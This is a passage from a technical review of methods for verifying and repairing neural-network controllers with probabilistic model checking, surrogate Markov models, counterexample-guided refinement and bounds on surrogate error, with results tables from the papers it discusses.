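Many networks output a probability for each action. Early versions of COOL-MC followed only the most likely action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) instead includes every action with a probability above zero and weights its transitions by that probability, as in the general formula for an induced Markov chain.

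They compare the two approaches on simplified video games and a grid with moving obstacles.

| Environment | Event | Likeliest action only | States | All actions | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Crosses the road safely | 0.70 | 123 | 0.70 | 496 |
| Avoidance | Collides within 100 steps | 0.84 | 625 | 0.84 | 15,625 |
| Crazy Climber | Ever collides | 0.00 | 8,192 | 1.00 | 40,960 |

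In Crazy Climber, the policy appears perfectly safe if the calculation assumes it always takes its likeliest action, but certain to collide if the calculation uses its full action probabilities. The query has no deadline, so even a tiny chance of a wrong move at each step can add up to certainty. A time limit would give a more informative number. Developers sometimes deploy a network so that it always takes its likeliest action, so either calculation can be appropriate, provided it matches the version that will run.

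Including every action is slow, and on Avoidance it raised the time from 1.5 seconds to 1,325. In all three environments, the chain has as many states as the whole MDP, so restricting the search to states the policy can reach saves nothing. This is likely to happen with any softmax output, because softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero.

### A language model that writes and repairs weights

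*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses the same exact check in a repair loop. A language model writes every weight of a small network as text, without training runs, and edits the weights if the check fails.

This is possible because simple combinations of ReLU neurons can represent rules exactly. If the closing speed v is a whole number, then

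relu(v − 2) − relu(v − 3)

is 1 when v is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. If g₁ and g₂ are two such values, relu(g₁ + g₂ − 1) is 1 only when both are 1. A large weight from that neuron to the output for "brake" then makes the network brake whenever both conditions hold.

The method has three steps:

1. The language model receives the PRISM code of the environment, the requirement and the shape of the network. It writes the weights and lists 5 to 20 states with the action it intends in each. A program runs the network on these states and returns any mismatches.
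2. Storm solves the MDP and computes the best actions in every state. The language model sees up to 200 states where the network chooses a different action, and edits the weights.
3. COOL-MC builds the chain and Storm computes the probability. If it misses the requirement, the language model edits the weights again.

In step 3, the language model receives the computed probability, the network's actions in up to 200 reachable states, and one simulated run. The feedback does not mark which states cause the violation, so the language model must infer them from the PRISM code. Storm could identify these states with little extra computation.

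Gross tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on three environments with up to 14,551 states. All 18 runs produced, at step 1, a network with the best achievable probability, so there was nothing to repair using model-checking feedback. Six of these networks controlled a taxi that had to complete two jobs. Four also completed three jobs with probability 1, although the language model never saw that task, and the other two did so with probability 0.

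A harder requirement was that the taxi finish both jobs and never have fewer than four units of fuel while carrying a passenger. All six runs ended with a network that satisfies it, and only one needed the model-checking feedback. In that run, the first network already met the requirement with probability 1. Step 2 raised the network's agreement with the best actions from 37.9% to 98.4% of states but lowered that probability to 0. One round of step 3 restored it to 1.

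This is the only evidence that the language model can use Storm's feedback, and all it did was undo damage from the previous step. Checking the first network before editing it would have avoided the problem. The run does show that agreement can be a poor measure of safety, since a network that was right in 98.4% of states always failed.

The networks had at most two layers of 32 neurons, yet in 40 of 95 answers the network had the wrong shape, usually because a matrix had one or two rows too many or too few. Gross suggests using step 3 to repair networks trained by reinforcement learning, which would be closer to the repair problem here, but has not tested this.

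### Bounding the network over regions of states

A car's speed and distance are continuous, so no program can query a network in every state. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the states into regions. For each region, they compute the lowest and highest probability that the network might assign to each action in that region. They also compute a region that contains every state each action could lead to from there. The result is an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. A version of PRISM then finds the highest probability of failure that these ranges allow within a fixed number of steps.

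Every approximation errs towards overestimating the probability of failure. If part of a region is unsafe, for example, the method treats all of it as unsafe. The computed value is therefore an upper bound on the original network's true probability of failure from every starting state. If the required limit is 0.005, a bound of 0.004 proves that the network meets it, but a bound of 0.03 neither proves nor refutes this, because the true probability could be 0.03 or 0.0001.

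Suppose a region contains all cars between 10 and 20 metres behind a truck. The network coasts with a probability between 0.02 and 0.10, depending on the distance, and otherwise brakes. Coasting makes some of these cars crash on the next step, so the upper bound on the crash probability is 0.10. Splitting the region at 15 metres lowers the bound to 0.04 without any change to the car or the network. In the nearer half, the network coasts with a probability of at most 0.04. In the farther half, it coasts more often, but coasting there never causes a crash on the next step.

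To find the ranges, Bacci and Parker solve two optimisation problems for each action and region, which give the lowest and highest output before the softmax layer. Suppose the output for braking lies between 1 and 2 and the output for coasting between 0 and 1. The probability of braking is then at least e¹/(e¹ + e¹) = 0.50 and at most e²/(e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88. The real range may be narrower, because the network may never produce both extremes in the same state. Bacci and Parker split each region until the range for every action is narrower than a chosen width.

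The tested networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The environments were deterministic, so all the randomness came from the network. The table shows some of the results. "Reuse" means merging a new region into an older one that contains it, which saves time but can loosen the bound.

| Task | Steps | Shape of regions | Width allowed | Reuse | Bound | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
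| Bouncing ball | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | 0.5 | no | 0.12 | 52 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles | 0.5 | no | 0.057 | 69 |

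All three bouncing-ball results are for the same network, which never fails within 20 steps, so a bound of 0.63 can come entirely from the approximation. For cruise control, the true value is at most 0.031, so the 0.62 is at least 20 times too high.

The number of steps is a more serious limit. The runs were typically the longest the method could handle in three hours. In the cruise-control task, a car may start 3 metres behind another and 4 metres per second faster, and it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. It would need 8 metres to match speeds, so it crashes after about 0.84 seconds whatever the network does. The bound of 0.031 can hold only because seven steps cover less time than that.

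Mosaic's surrogate covers a similar task and answers a query in a tenth of a second, but its answer is an estimate with no guarantee. Nobody can yet compute a proof for a whole trip.

### Splitting groups of states with counterexamples

Bacci and Parker split a region wherever the network's probabilities vary, even if the variation has no effect on safety. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) splits groups of states only when a counterexample requires it. The method handles finite environments that are too large to enumerate, sets no time limit on runs, and assumes that the network always picks its highest-scoring action.

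The groups come from predicates, which are conditions such as "distance < 20". States that satisfy the same predicates form one group, called an abstract state. A solver that can reason about neural networks checks whether a group contains any state in which the network chooses a given action with given consequences. If so, the abstract model includes that transition. The initial model has a single predicate, which separates unsafe states from all others.

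If the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state in this model is within the limit, the network is safe. Otherwise, the method collects abstract paths, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds the limit, as Han and colleagues do. It then makes four checks, with the cheaper ones first:

1. whether the environment allows each path, ignoring the network
2. whether enough of these paths can begin in the same state to exceed the limit
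3. whether the network would choose the actions on each of those paths
4. whether all of them can occur under the network from one common starting state

A counterexample that passes all four checks is real and proves that the network violates the limit. If a check fails, the method adds predicates that separate the states responsible and builds a finer model. For example, suppose the paths to a crash all involve accelerating, but the network accelerates only when the road is clear. A new predicate about distance can separate states where the road is clear from states where it isn't. The process must end because the number of states is finite, but in the worst case it has to separate them all.

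Vinzent and colleagues get a lower bound as well as an upper one by varying the limit. Their benchmarks are planning problems, such as one in which a network stacks blocks that may fall onto the table. The results table covers some of the networks trained without regard to the cost of moves. Each network has two hidden layers, and each run had up to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

| Problem | Neurons per layer | Probability of an unsafe state | Time (s) |
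|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 |
| 4 blocks | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 31,376 |
| Sliding puzzle | 32 | 0.10 to 1 | out of time or memory |
| Transport | 32 | 0.10 to 1 | out of time or memory |

The method finished on 16 of 32 problems, narrowing the range to a width of 0.05 or less. In ten of these, the network reached an unsafe state with a probability of at least 0.95, so it found an intermediate probability in only six. On eight problems, the counterexample grew to more than 10,000 paths. Representing counterexamples as sets of critical states might avoid this growth, but the four checks work on paths.

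With four blocks, the time rises from 18 seconds to over two hours as the network grows, because the solver has to account for every neuron. Vinzent and colleagues also gave the problems to Storm, PRISM and three other model checkers, which solved almost none of them. However, they encoded the network as part of the model rather than querying it from outside, as COOL-MC does. That approach might work where the network reaches only a small part of the environment.

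### Training a network that is easy to verify

Bounding a network's output over a region is difficult because the output varies within the region. Jin, Tian and colleagues avoid this in *Trainify* by training the network on regions from the start. Its inputs are the lower and upper ends of the intervals that contain the current state, not the exact values. In MountainCar, for example, these are the ends of a position interval and a speed interval. Every state in a region therefore leads to the same action, which a single query to the network returns.

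To check the network, Jin and colleagues apply that action to the whole region. For example, if the position is between 0 and 0.2 and the speed between 0 and 0.02, the next position is between 0 and 0.22. They enclose all possible next states in a box and add a transition to every region that the box touches. A model checker then examines the resulting graph. If a requirement fails, they split the regions where it fails, continue training on the finer set, and check again, repeating this until all the requirements hold.

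Splitting a region makes the next check more precise and lets the network act differently in the two halves. Carr and colleagues, by contrast, change only the training data. Jin and colleagues do not check whether a counterexample is real, so some splits are unnecessary and add rounds.

The final network met its requirement in all 16 combinations of network and requirement tested. For networks given ordinary training, Verisig 2.0, a tool that bounds the states a network can reach, proved the requirement in only eight of the same combinations. Verisig also slowed down sharply as networks grew. For MountainCar, increasing the neurons per layer from 16 to 200 raised its time from 45.5 seconds to 3,709, while the time to check the region-based networks rose from 26.8 seconds to 29.1.

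Jin and colleagues doubt that training, verifying and then retraining an ordinary network makes it more reliable, because changing the weights can unpredictably affect whether it meets a requirement. Their own retraining has the same problem, but checking the result takes little enough computation to repeat after every round. However, the method cannot verify a network that someone has already trained. It also computes no probabilities, since it assumes a deterministic environment and requires the property to hold on every run.

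### Discarding unlikely branches and counting what they weigh

Some models generate a sequence one symbol at a time, as language models do. The text so far is a state, and the model itself gives the probability of each next symbol, so it already defines a Markov chain. This chain is far too large to build in full. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, keep only next symbols with a probability of at least 0.5%. They send the rest of the probability to a single "discarded" state, along with paths whose total probability is below 0.0001 or that exceed 20 symbols. For an event that occurs in a completed sequence,

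P(event in the pruned chain) ≤ P(event in the model) ≤ P(event in the pruned chain) + P(discarded)

The lower bound holds because every remaining path keeps its original probability. The upper bound is the probability if the event occurs on every discarded path. PRISM computes both, and the gap between them can never exceed 1, unlike the value bounds for latent models.

One of Spieker and colleagues' test models plans the manufacturing steps for a part. When trained on 70% of the data, it gets every test case right, but the discarded paths together have an average probability of 0.026. None of the remaining paths puts the steps in the wrong order, so the average probability of a wrong order is between 0 and 0.026. This range is too wide to show that the probability is at most 0.005. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5% to 0.01% still left a discarded probability of about 0.019. Spieker and colleagues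 can also restore the discarded branches that matter most, but for a model trained on 30% of the data, five rounds of this only reduced the median discarded probability from 0.048 to 0.035.

The same accounting could help with controllers that choose at random. COOL-MC could leave out very unlikely actions, send their probability to a discarded state, and report the resulting range, instead of keeping either the most likely action or all of them. This would work best over short periods, because discarding 1% of the remaining probability at each step removes about 63% of it after 100 steps.

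## Testing counterexamples on the real system and repairing the controller

A violation in a surrogate can mean that the controlled system really breaks the limit, that the surrogate has the wrong probabilities, or both. The network needs repair in the first case, and the surrogate needs more data or more states in the second. Retraining a network because of a spurious counterexample wastes at least a round of retraining and may break behaviour that was correct.

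In the earlier car example, the surrogate's crash probability is 0.0065 and the limit is 0.005. The real crash rate determines what to do next:

| Real crash rate | Surrogate | Controlled system | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0065 | right | breaks the limit | repair the network |
| 0.003 | wrong | meets the limit | refine the surrogate |
| 0.02 | wrong | breaks the limit | do both |

### Why one run cannot settle it

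When a requirement must hold on every run, one replay can prove a violation, as in Mosaic's search, but one replay cannot show that the probability of a crash exceeds a limit. A single crash could occur whether the real rate is 0.003 or 0.02, and at either rate at least 98% of runs end without one. Testers also cannot make other drivers repeat their random choices in a replay.

Testing the surrogate's figure therefore takes many runs. To estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of a larger error, the sample-size formula used for latent models becomes

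N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For the gap of 0.0015 between 0.0065 and 0.005, with δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 820,000 runs. This is more than needed here because the formula covers every possible probability, and counts of rare events vary less than the worst case. If the observed rate is 0.0065, about 11,000 runs, with some 70 crashes, are enough for a 95% confidence interval to exclude 0.005. A simulator can often produce 11,000 runs, but a test fleet may not be able to.

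### Probabilistic black-box checking

*Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) builds such a test into a loop called ProbBBC. ProbBBC extends black-box checking, a 1999 technique for systems without randomness. Black-box checking learns a finite automaton from a system's inputs and outputs, uses a model checker to find an input sequence that should cause a violation, and runs it on the system once. If no violation occurs, the automaton is wrong, and the run becomes new training data.

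ProbBBC needs a system that a tester can reset and feed one input at a time. For a neural controller, the system would be the network together with its environment, and an input might be "the car ahead brakes". ProbBBC aims to find the strategy for choosing inputs that makes an event, such as a crash, most likely.

1. Try out input sequences, count the outputs that follow, and fit an MDP. Histories with statistically similar futures share a state.
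2. Use PRISM to find the strategy that maximises the probability of the event in this MDP, and the value of that probability.
3. Run the strategy on the real system many times and count how often the event occurs. The system's state is hidden, so ProbBBC uses the outputs to track the matching state in the MDP. A t-test then assesses whether chance could explain the difference between the observed frequency and PRISM's value.
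4. If the two differ, look for a history after which the MDP predicts the next output badly. Add it to the learning data and go back to step 1.
5. If step 3 or 4 finds no error, compare the MDP and the system on random inputs. Stop if they still agree.

Step 5 is necessary because errors in the MDP can cancel out and the strategy may visit only part of the system. If the system produces an output that the MDP rules out, ProbBBC immediately returns to learning.

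Step 4 turns a wrong total into a specific correction. Suppose a history occurred n times and a given output followed k times. The MDP's probability p for that output counts as wrong if

|p − k/n| > √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For example, the MDP might assign probability 0.05 to a crash after "cruise, close" when the frequency in the records is 0.02. With δ = 0.05, the allowed difference is 0.068 after 400 records and 0.021 after 4,000, so the difference of 0.03 is large enough to detect the error only with the larger sample.

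Shijubo and colleagues replaced this formula with a fixed margin of 0.025 in their experiments and used 5,000 runs per comparison. That margin would be too large for a limit of 0.005, because a crash probability of 0.02 would be indistinguishable from zero in step 4.

The table shows the success rates of the strategies each method found, averaged over 20 attempts. ProbBlackReach is an earlier method that collects data mostly by following the best strategy so far. The last column shows results for ProbBBC without steps 3 and 4.

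| System and event | States | True maximum | ProbBBC | ProbBlackReach | No strategy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine: top prize within 17 steps | 471 | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.480 | 0.030 |
| MQTT message broker: crash within 17 steps | 62 | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.815 | 0.805 |
| TCP server: crash within 17 steps | 156 | 0.771 | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.019 |
| Large grid: robot reaches goal within 13 steps | 72 | 0.671 | 0.672 | 0.068 | 0.100 |
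| Coin protocol: finishes within 20 steps | 272 | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.218 | 0.113 |

Running the strategy on the real system makes a large difference in four of the five rows. The TCP results suggest why. Without the test, strategies for crashing the server within 5 steps succeeded with probability 0.189, but those for crashing it within 17 steps succeeded with probability only 0.019. A crash within 5 steps is also a crash within 17, so the 5-step strategies would have met the 17-step deadline about ten times as often. The model checker had probably chosen longer routes that led to a crash only in the surrogate.

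Shijubo and colleagues prove that the learned MDP converges to the real system with probability 1. The proof assumes that the system has finitely many states and that the current state, the input and the next output together determine the next state. Neither a car with continuous speeds nor a recurrent network with real-valued memory meets these assumptions. Convergence in the limit also does not bound the learned MDP's error when the loop stops.

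The method is slow even for small systems. These experiments used between 1.2 and 15 million steps each, and random grids with 196 states took about 3.5 hours. In the fitted curve, running time grows as the number of states to the power 3.38. At that rate, a system as large as Mosaic's 1,507-state surrogate would take about four months. None of the benchmarks contains a neural controller, and ProbBBC does not change the system it tests.

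### Violations that the surrogate misses

A surrogate can also be too optimistic, so that a controller passes the check and then fails in reality. Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2021), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, use such failures to improve a surrogate of a perception system, which turns camera images into estimates such as the distance to an obstacle. An expert supplies a simple model of the vehicle's motion. The loop learns how wrong the estimates can be:

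1. Find controller parameters that keep the vehicle safe in the surrogate. The first surrogate assumes perfect perception.
2. Search a detailed simulator for runs in which this controller fails. If a fixed number of attempts finds none, stop and report success.
3. Add the failed runs to the data and group similar data points into clusters. Each cluster covers a box of vehicle states and gets linear lower and upper bounds that contain all its recorded estimates.
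4. Go back to step 1 with the new surrogate. Stop and report failure if the surrogate has not changed or no safe parameters exist.

One failed run is enough here to show that the safety requirement is violated, because the simulator is deterministic and every run must be safe. The surrogate has ranges of possible estimates without probabilities, so the controller has to work for every value in the range.

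In the first case study, a car steers back to the centre of its lane. The steering command is p₁ × heading error + p₂ × estimated distance from the centre. A compass and a map give the heading accurately, but the distance is estimated from a camera. The first surrogate led to p₁ = −0.5 and p₂ = −0.8, but the simulator search found failures with these values. After a couple of rounds and 11 failed runs, the loop arrived at p₁ = −3.93 and p₂ = −0.63. The new controller relies mainly on the heading, and the search found no more failures. Ghosh and colleagues note that uniformly random simulations had not produced these failures.

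In the second, a neural network estimates the distance to traffic cones, and the car must stop before them without being hit from behind. The controller uses the estimate only when it is below p₁ metres. Above that, the car slows to p₂ metres per second. The first value of p₁ was 25, but the estimate was sometimes below 25 metres when the cones were much farther away, so the car braked early and the car behind hit it. In the next round, the remaining failures all involved a broken-down car similar in colour to the cones. After 40 failed runs, the loop produced p₁ = 16.5 and p₂ = 7.6, and the search found no further failures.

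The repair leaves the perception network unchanged and consists of two new numbers in a conventional controller. This is sensible when the network's errors occur only in situations that a controller can recognise. But the final controller has not been proved safe. The surrogate assumes zero error outside the recorded clusters, and a search that finds no failure may have missed one, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge.

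### Using counterexamples as negative examples

Once a violation is confirmed on the real system, the counterexample can be used to train the controller. One way is to retrain from critical states. Zhou and Li, in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, instead treat the counterexample as a demonstration of what to avoid.

The learner infers a reward, a weighted sum of state features, from an expert's demonstrations. It then computes the best policy for that reward in an MDP. Expert demonstrations rarely include failures, so they may not reveal which states are dangerous. On an 8×8 grid, the expert's own policy entered an unsafe area within 64 steps with probability 24.6%, but all 10,000 demonstrations avoided it. The learned policy entered the area with probability 82.6%.

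To correct this, Zhou and Li check each learned policy with PRISM. If it breaks the limit, another tool extracts a counterexample, a set of paths as Han and colleagues define it. The learner then looks for weights w, with a length of at most 1, that maximise the smallest value of

w · [k(μ_E − μ_π) + (1 − k)(μ_σ − μ_cex)]

Each μ is a vector of average discounted feature totals. The subscripts stand for the expert (E), any two safe policies found so far (π and σ), and any counterexample (cex). The first term pulls the new policy towards the expert, and the second pushes it away from the failures. k starts at 1, where the algorithm only imitates the expert, and falls each time a new policy is unsafe. The algorithm starts with a policy known to be safe and returns the safe policy closest to the expert.

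On the grid, a limit of 20% gave a policy with an unsafe probability of 19.0%, and a limit of 5% gave 4.2%. The next table covers cart-pole, where a violation means the pole leans too far while the cart is off-centre.

| Limit | Violation probability in the MDP | Average steps balanced, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| none (imitation only) | 49.1% | 165 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
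| safest possible policy | 0% | 8 |

The guarantee applies to the MDP, which for cart-pole is a surrogate built from sampled data. Zhou and Li ran each policy 5,000 times in the simulator to measure how long the pole stayed up, but did not report how many runs violated the requirement. That count would have tested the computed probabilities directly. Their policies are also not neural networks.

In *Verification and repair of control policies for safe reinforcement learning*, Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella (2017) also use probabilistic model checking to bound the risk of a learned policy, then repair the policy to meet a stated bound. They compare several kinds of repair on an artificially generated problem. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) describes using minimal violating sub-models, which resemble critical subsystems, to guide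 reinforcement learning.

### How a repair can break correct behaviour

Boetius and Leue (2024) distinguish repair, which makes an existing agent safe, from safe reinforcement learning, which imposes safety requirements during learning. An existing agent usually has correct behaviour worth keeping. Retraining may break that behaviour, because a change to the weights that makes a car brake earlier behind a truck may also make it brake on an empty road.

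Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, measure this damage and try to prevent it. They divide the possible starting states into small regions. The tool Verisig tries to prove that every run from a region succeeds, and the researchers also simulate 100 starts from each region. Their algorithm, ISAR, then works as follows:

1. Pick the failing region that seems easiest to repair, using the robustness scores of its simulated runs.
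2. Add small random changes to all the network's weights, up to 100 times. Keep a change if it improves the objective below, or occasionally if it makes it slightly worse.
3. Reject any change that makes a sampled start in a protected region fail. The protected regions are those that Verisig proved safe and those already repaired.
4. Repeat with the next failing region, and run Verisig again at the end.

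The objective in step 2 is

average score of the failing starts + λ · average logarithm of the protected starts' scores

The logarithm falls steeply as a score approaches zero, so the objective discourages changes that bring a protected start close to failure. The weight λ sets the balance between protection and repair.

The first controller steers an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. The second drives a car up a hill within 110 seconds. The unprotected version uses the same random search without the logarithm or step 3.

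| Task and method | Proved regions before | Proofs lost | Failing regions repaired | Proved regions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, unprotected | 141 | 9 | 730 of 896 | 132 |
| Underwater vehicle, ISAR | 141 | 0 | 730 of 896 | 173 |
| Mountain car, unprotected | 366 | 29 | 189 of 523 | 485 |
| Mountain car, ISAR | 366 | 0 | 123 of 523 | 469 |

Repair fixed 81.4% of the failing regions for the underwater vehicle, with or without protection. On the mountain car, protection reduced the share from 36.1% to 23.5%. Gradient ascent, the usual way to adjust weights, repaired nothing on either task because every attempted step made a protected start fail.

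A region counts as repaired if none of 100 sampled starting points fails. A region where 1% of starting points fail would still pass that test 37% of the time. For the underwater vehicle, ISAR repaired 730 regions by this standard, but the number of regions with a proof rose by only 32.

A region can also lose its proof without starting to fail. The totals for the underwater vehicle imply that none of the nine regions that lost their proofs had a failing sample afterwards. On the mountain car, however, the totals imply that 29 regions with no failing sample before the unprotected repair had one after it, compared with ten after ISAR. Those ten must be among the 11 regions that had neither a proof nor a sampled failure, which ISAR did not protect. Adding such regions to the protected set would be a simple improvement.

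For the underwater vehicle, the repair took seven rounds of about four minutes each. Verification took much longer, about 130 processor-hours for all 2,000 regions at 233 seconds per region. For the mountain car, verification took about 490 processor-hours. ISAR needs this verification both before and after the repair.

### Patching single cells

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, avoid changing the weights. Their method, ReachECO, works on networks built from Boolean lookup tables. These networks round their inputs, which divides the state space into cells with one fixed action each, much like the region-based networks of Jin and colleagues. A repair adds a stored correction to the action in selected cells and zero everywhere else:

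new action = old action + correction for the current cell

ReachECO finds the corrections from a failed verification:

1. Compute boxes that contain every state the system could reach, one step at a time, until a box might lead to an unsafe state.
2. Look for a different action that keeps all states in that box safe for one step. If there is none, go back a step and look for actions that keep the system safe for two steps, and so on.
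3. Use a constraint solver to choose one action per cell that satisfies the conditions from all the failures found so far, while staying close to the original controller.
4. Apply the corrections and resume verification from the earliest step they affect.

Going back is necessary because the last action before a crash is often not the mistake. For example, a car may already be going too fast for braking to prevent the crash.

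The method certified all nine controllers in the experiments. Cruise control had five controllers, docking had three, and the obstacle course had one.

| Task | Time | Size of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 19 seconds on average | 12.6% of the controller's choices |
| Docking | 15 to 65 minutes | 0 to 3,309 cells, under 0.001% of all cells |
| Obstacle course | 42 seconds | 39 cells |

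Kresse and colleagues also compared patching with retraining on cruise control. When both methods were given the exact set of states that make a collision unavoidable, patching took 2 seconds and changed 8% of the controller's choices, while retraining the same kind of network took 25 seconds and changed 97%. When they were given only the definition of a collision, patching still succeeded, but none of the retrained controllers was safe in every test run.

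Some of these repairs may address spurious violations. The obstacle-course controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, and some of its patched cells lie where those runs almost never went. Kresse and colleagues explain that the failures could be real but rare, or could come from boxes that are too large. They patch the cells without checking which explanation is correct. This is reasonable when a needless patch changes the action in only one small cell, whereas needless retraining can change the controller everywhere.

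The final certificate holds for every run from the chosen starting states if the equations of motion are correct. However, the method needs a controller with fixed cells, and the experiments cover only systems with few state variables. Patching a cell can also change where a run goes after passing through it, even though the actions in other cells stay the same. Resuming verification checks whether the changed runs are safe, but not other aspects of their performance.

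Neither ISAR nor ReachECO uses a distilled Markov surrogate. Both verify the network together with equations of motion, and both require success on every run, so neither computes a probability. Local patches could still help with a probabilistic limit, because the old and new controllers behave identically until a run enters a patched cell. Therefore

P_new(crash) ≤ P_old(crash without entering a patched cell) + P_old(entering a patched cell)

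Suppose 0.1% of the old runs crashed without entering a patched cell and 0.3% entered one. Then the new crash probability is at most 0.4%, apart from sampling error, and calculating this bound requires no new runs. Retraining gives no such bound, because it may change any action. But the bound is useful only when runs rarely enter the patched cells. In the car example, 10% of trips enter "close", so a patch there would still need new runs.

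## How errors in the surrogate change the computed probability

If a surrogate gives a crash probability of 0.004, the user needs to know how far the network's crash probability could be from it. Most of the systems described so far measure something easier, such as how often the surrogate picks the same action as the network. The table shows what each system reports.

| System | Actions | Safety labels | Return | Transition probabilities | Checked probability |
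|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carr and colleagues | 84–90% agreement (network and training data only) | | | | |
| Lexpop | | | gap under 5% | | gap up to 0.03 |
| Mosaic | | 86% to over 99.9% agreement | | | |
| Latent models, 2023 | | | gap up to 4.33 | estimated loss up to 0.65 | |
| Latent models for rooms, 2024 | | | | estimated loss up to 0.78 | up to 700 times too high, or more |
| VIPER | | | same full score on Pong | | |
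| Drone trees | 97.9% agreement | | | | 0.3% computed, 0.2% simulated |
| ProbBBC | | | | | tested in every round |

Action agreement counts a harmless difference on an empty road the same as a fatal one behind a truck. Mosaic's label agreement does not test the transition probabilities. Average returns can nearly match while crash rates differ. Suppose a trip earns 100 points and a crash earns none. If the surrogate crashes on 0.2% of trips and the network on 1%, their average returns are 99.8 and 99.0, which differ by less than 1%, but the surrogate's crash rate is one fifth of the network's. Distances between transition probabilities are more useful because they bound the error in every checked probability, but the bound is often very loose.

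Only the last column gives the answer the user needs. It requires an independent estimate of the network's crash probability, usually from simulation, and anyone who has a precise estimate no longer needs the surrogate's figure. The surrogate can still help to find critical states, but a matching crash probability does not show that it finds the right ones, because two errors can cancel. Comparing frequent events, such as coming close to another car within ten steps, takes far fewer runs, although a surrogate that predicts near misses well may be wrong about how they end.

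### From errors per step to errors per run

Suppose the environment model is exact and the surrogate replaces only the network. If the network and the surrogate start in the same state and face the same random events, such as the same behaviour by other drivers, they stay in the same state as long as they choose the same actions. If only one of them crashes, they must have chosen different actions at some step.

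Let e₁ be the probability that they disagree at step 1, e₂ the probability that the network reaches a state at step 2 where the surrogate would act differently, and so on. The probability of at least one disagreement within H steps is at most the sum of these. If e is their average, then

|P_network(crash within H steps) − P_surrogate(crash within H steps)| ≤ H · e

If the controllers choose actions at random, e is the average total variation distance between their action probabilities. If the surrogate also replaces the environment, the same argument works with next states in place of actions. The value bound for latent models has the same form, with γ/(1 − γ) in place of H.

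With e = 0.01 and H = 50, the bound is 0.5, which is too loose to verify a limit of 0.005. The true difference can be nearly that large. If the network never crashes and every disagreement makes the surrogate crash, the surrogate crashes with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.39.

The bound is useful only if the surrogate and the controller agree almost perfectly. If the surrogate's crash probability is 0.004, the difference must be at most 0.001 to guarantee the limit of 0.005, so e can be at most 0.00002, or one disagreement in 50,000 steps. About 3,000 runs without a disagreement would establish this with 95% confidence, whereas showing directly that a crash rate of 0.004 is below 0.005 would take about 14,000 runs. A surrogate this accurate would save a lot of simulation, but the best action agreement in the table is 97.9%.

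Counting the runs that contain a disagreement gives a tighter bound than counting the steps, because disagreements often cluster. If one run in ten contains five disagreements and the others contain none, e is still 0.01 over 50 steps, but the two controllers behave identically in 90% of runs, so their crash probabilities differ by at most 0.1.

Even this bound treats every disagreement as if it could change the outcome. For the drone trees, 2.1% disagreement over 200 steps gives a bound of 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Yet the computed and simulated collision rates differed by only 0.1 percentage points, so most disagreements must have been harmless or cancelled out.

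A lemma that Bastani and colleagues prove for rewards gives the exact difference. Let v(s) be the network's crash probability from state s over the remaining steps, and let q(s, a) be the crash probability if the system takes action a first and the network controls it from then on. Then

P_surrogate(crash) − P_network(crash) = H · average of [q(s, surrogate's action) − v(s)]

The average is over the states the surrogate visits when it is in control. States where the surrogate and the neural controller agree contribute zero. If they disagree on 1% of steps and each disagreement adds 0.002 to the crash probability, their crash probabilities over 50 steps differ by 50 × 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.001.

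To estimate how much a disagreement between the surrogate and the neural controller changes the probability, a tester could run the surrogate in a simulator, stop at the disagreement, and continue from there many times with each of the two actions. This takes many simulations, but it would show which disagreements matter. VIPER's weights are based on a similar idea.

Bounds on total reward can be much worse than bounds on a single probability, because one wrong action can raise a crash probability by at most 1 but can forfeit the reward from every remaining step. Bastani and colleagues point out that the earlier bound for DAgger can therefore grow with the square of the number of steps. Their own bound grows linearly, provided that the tree is accurate in the states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

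### Rare situations, and where to measure disagreement

Suppose a car cuts in front of the controlled car on one step in 1,000. The network always brakes in time, but the surrogate never does. They agree on 99.9% of steps, but about 5% of 50-step runs contain a cut-in, so the surrogate's crash probability is about 0.05 and the network's is zero. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the surrogate brakes in time and the network doesn't, the surrogate passes the check with a crash probability of zero, but the network crashes in about 5% of runs.

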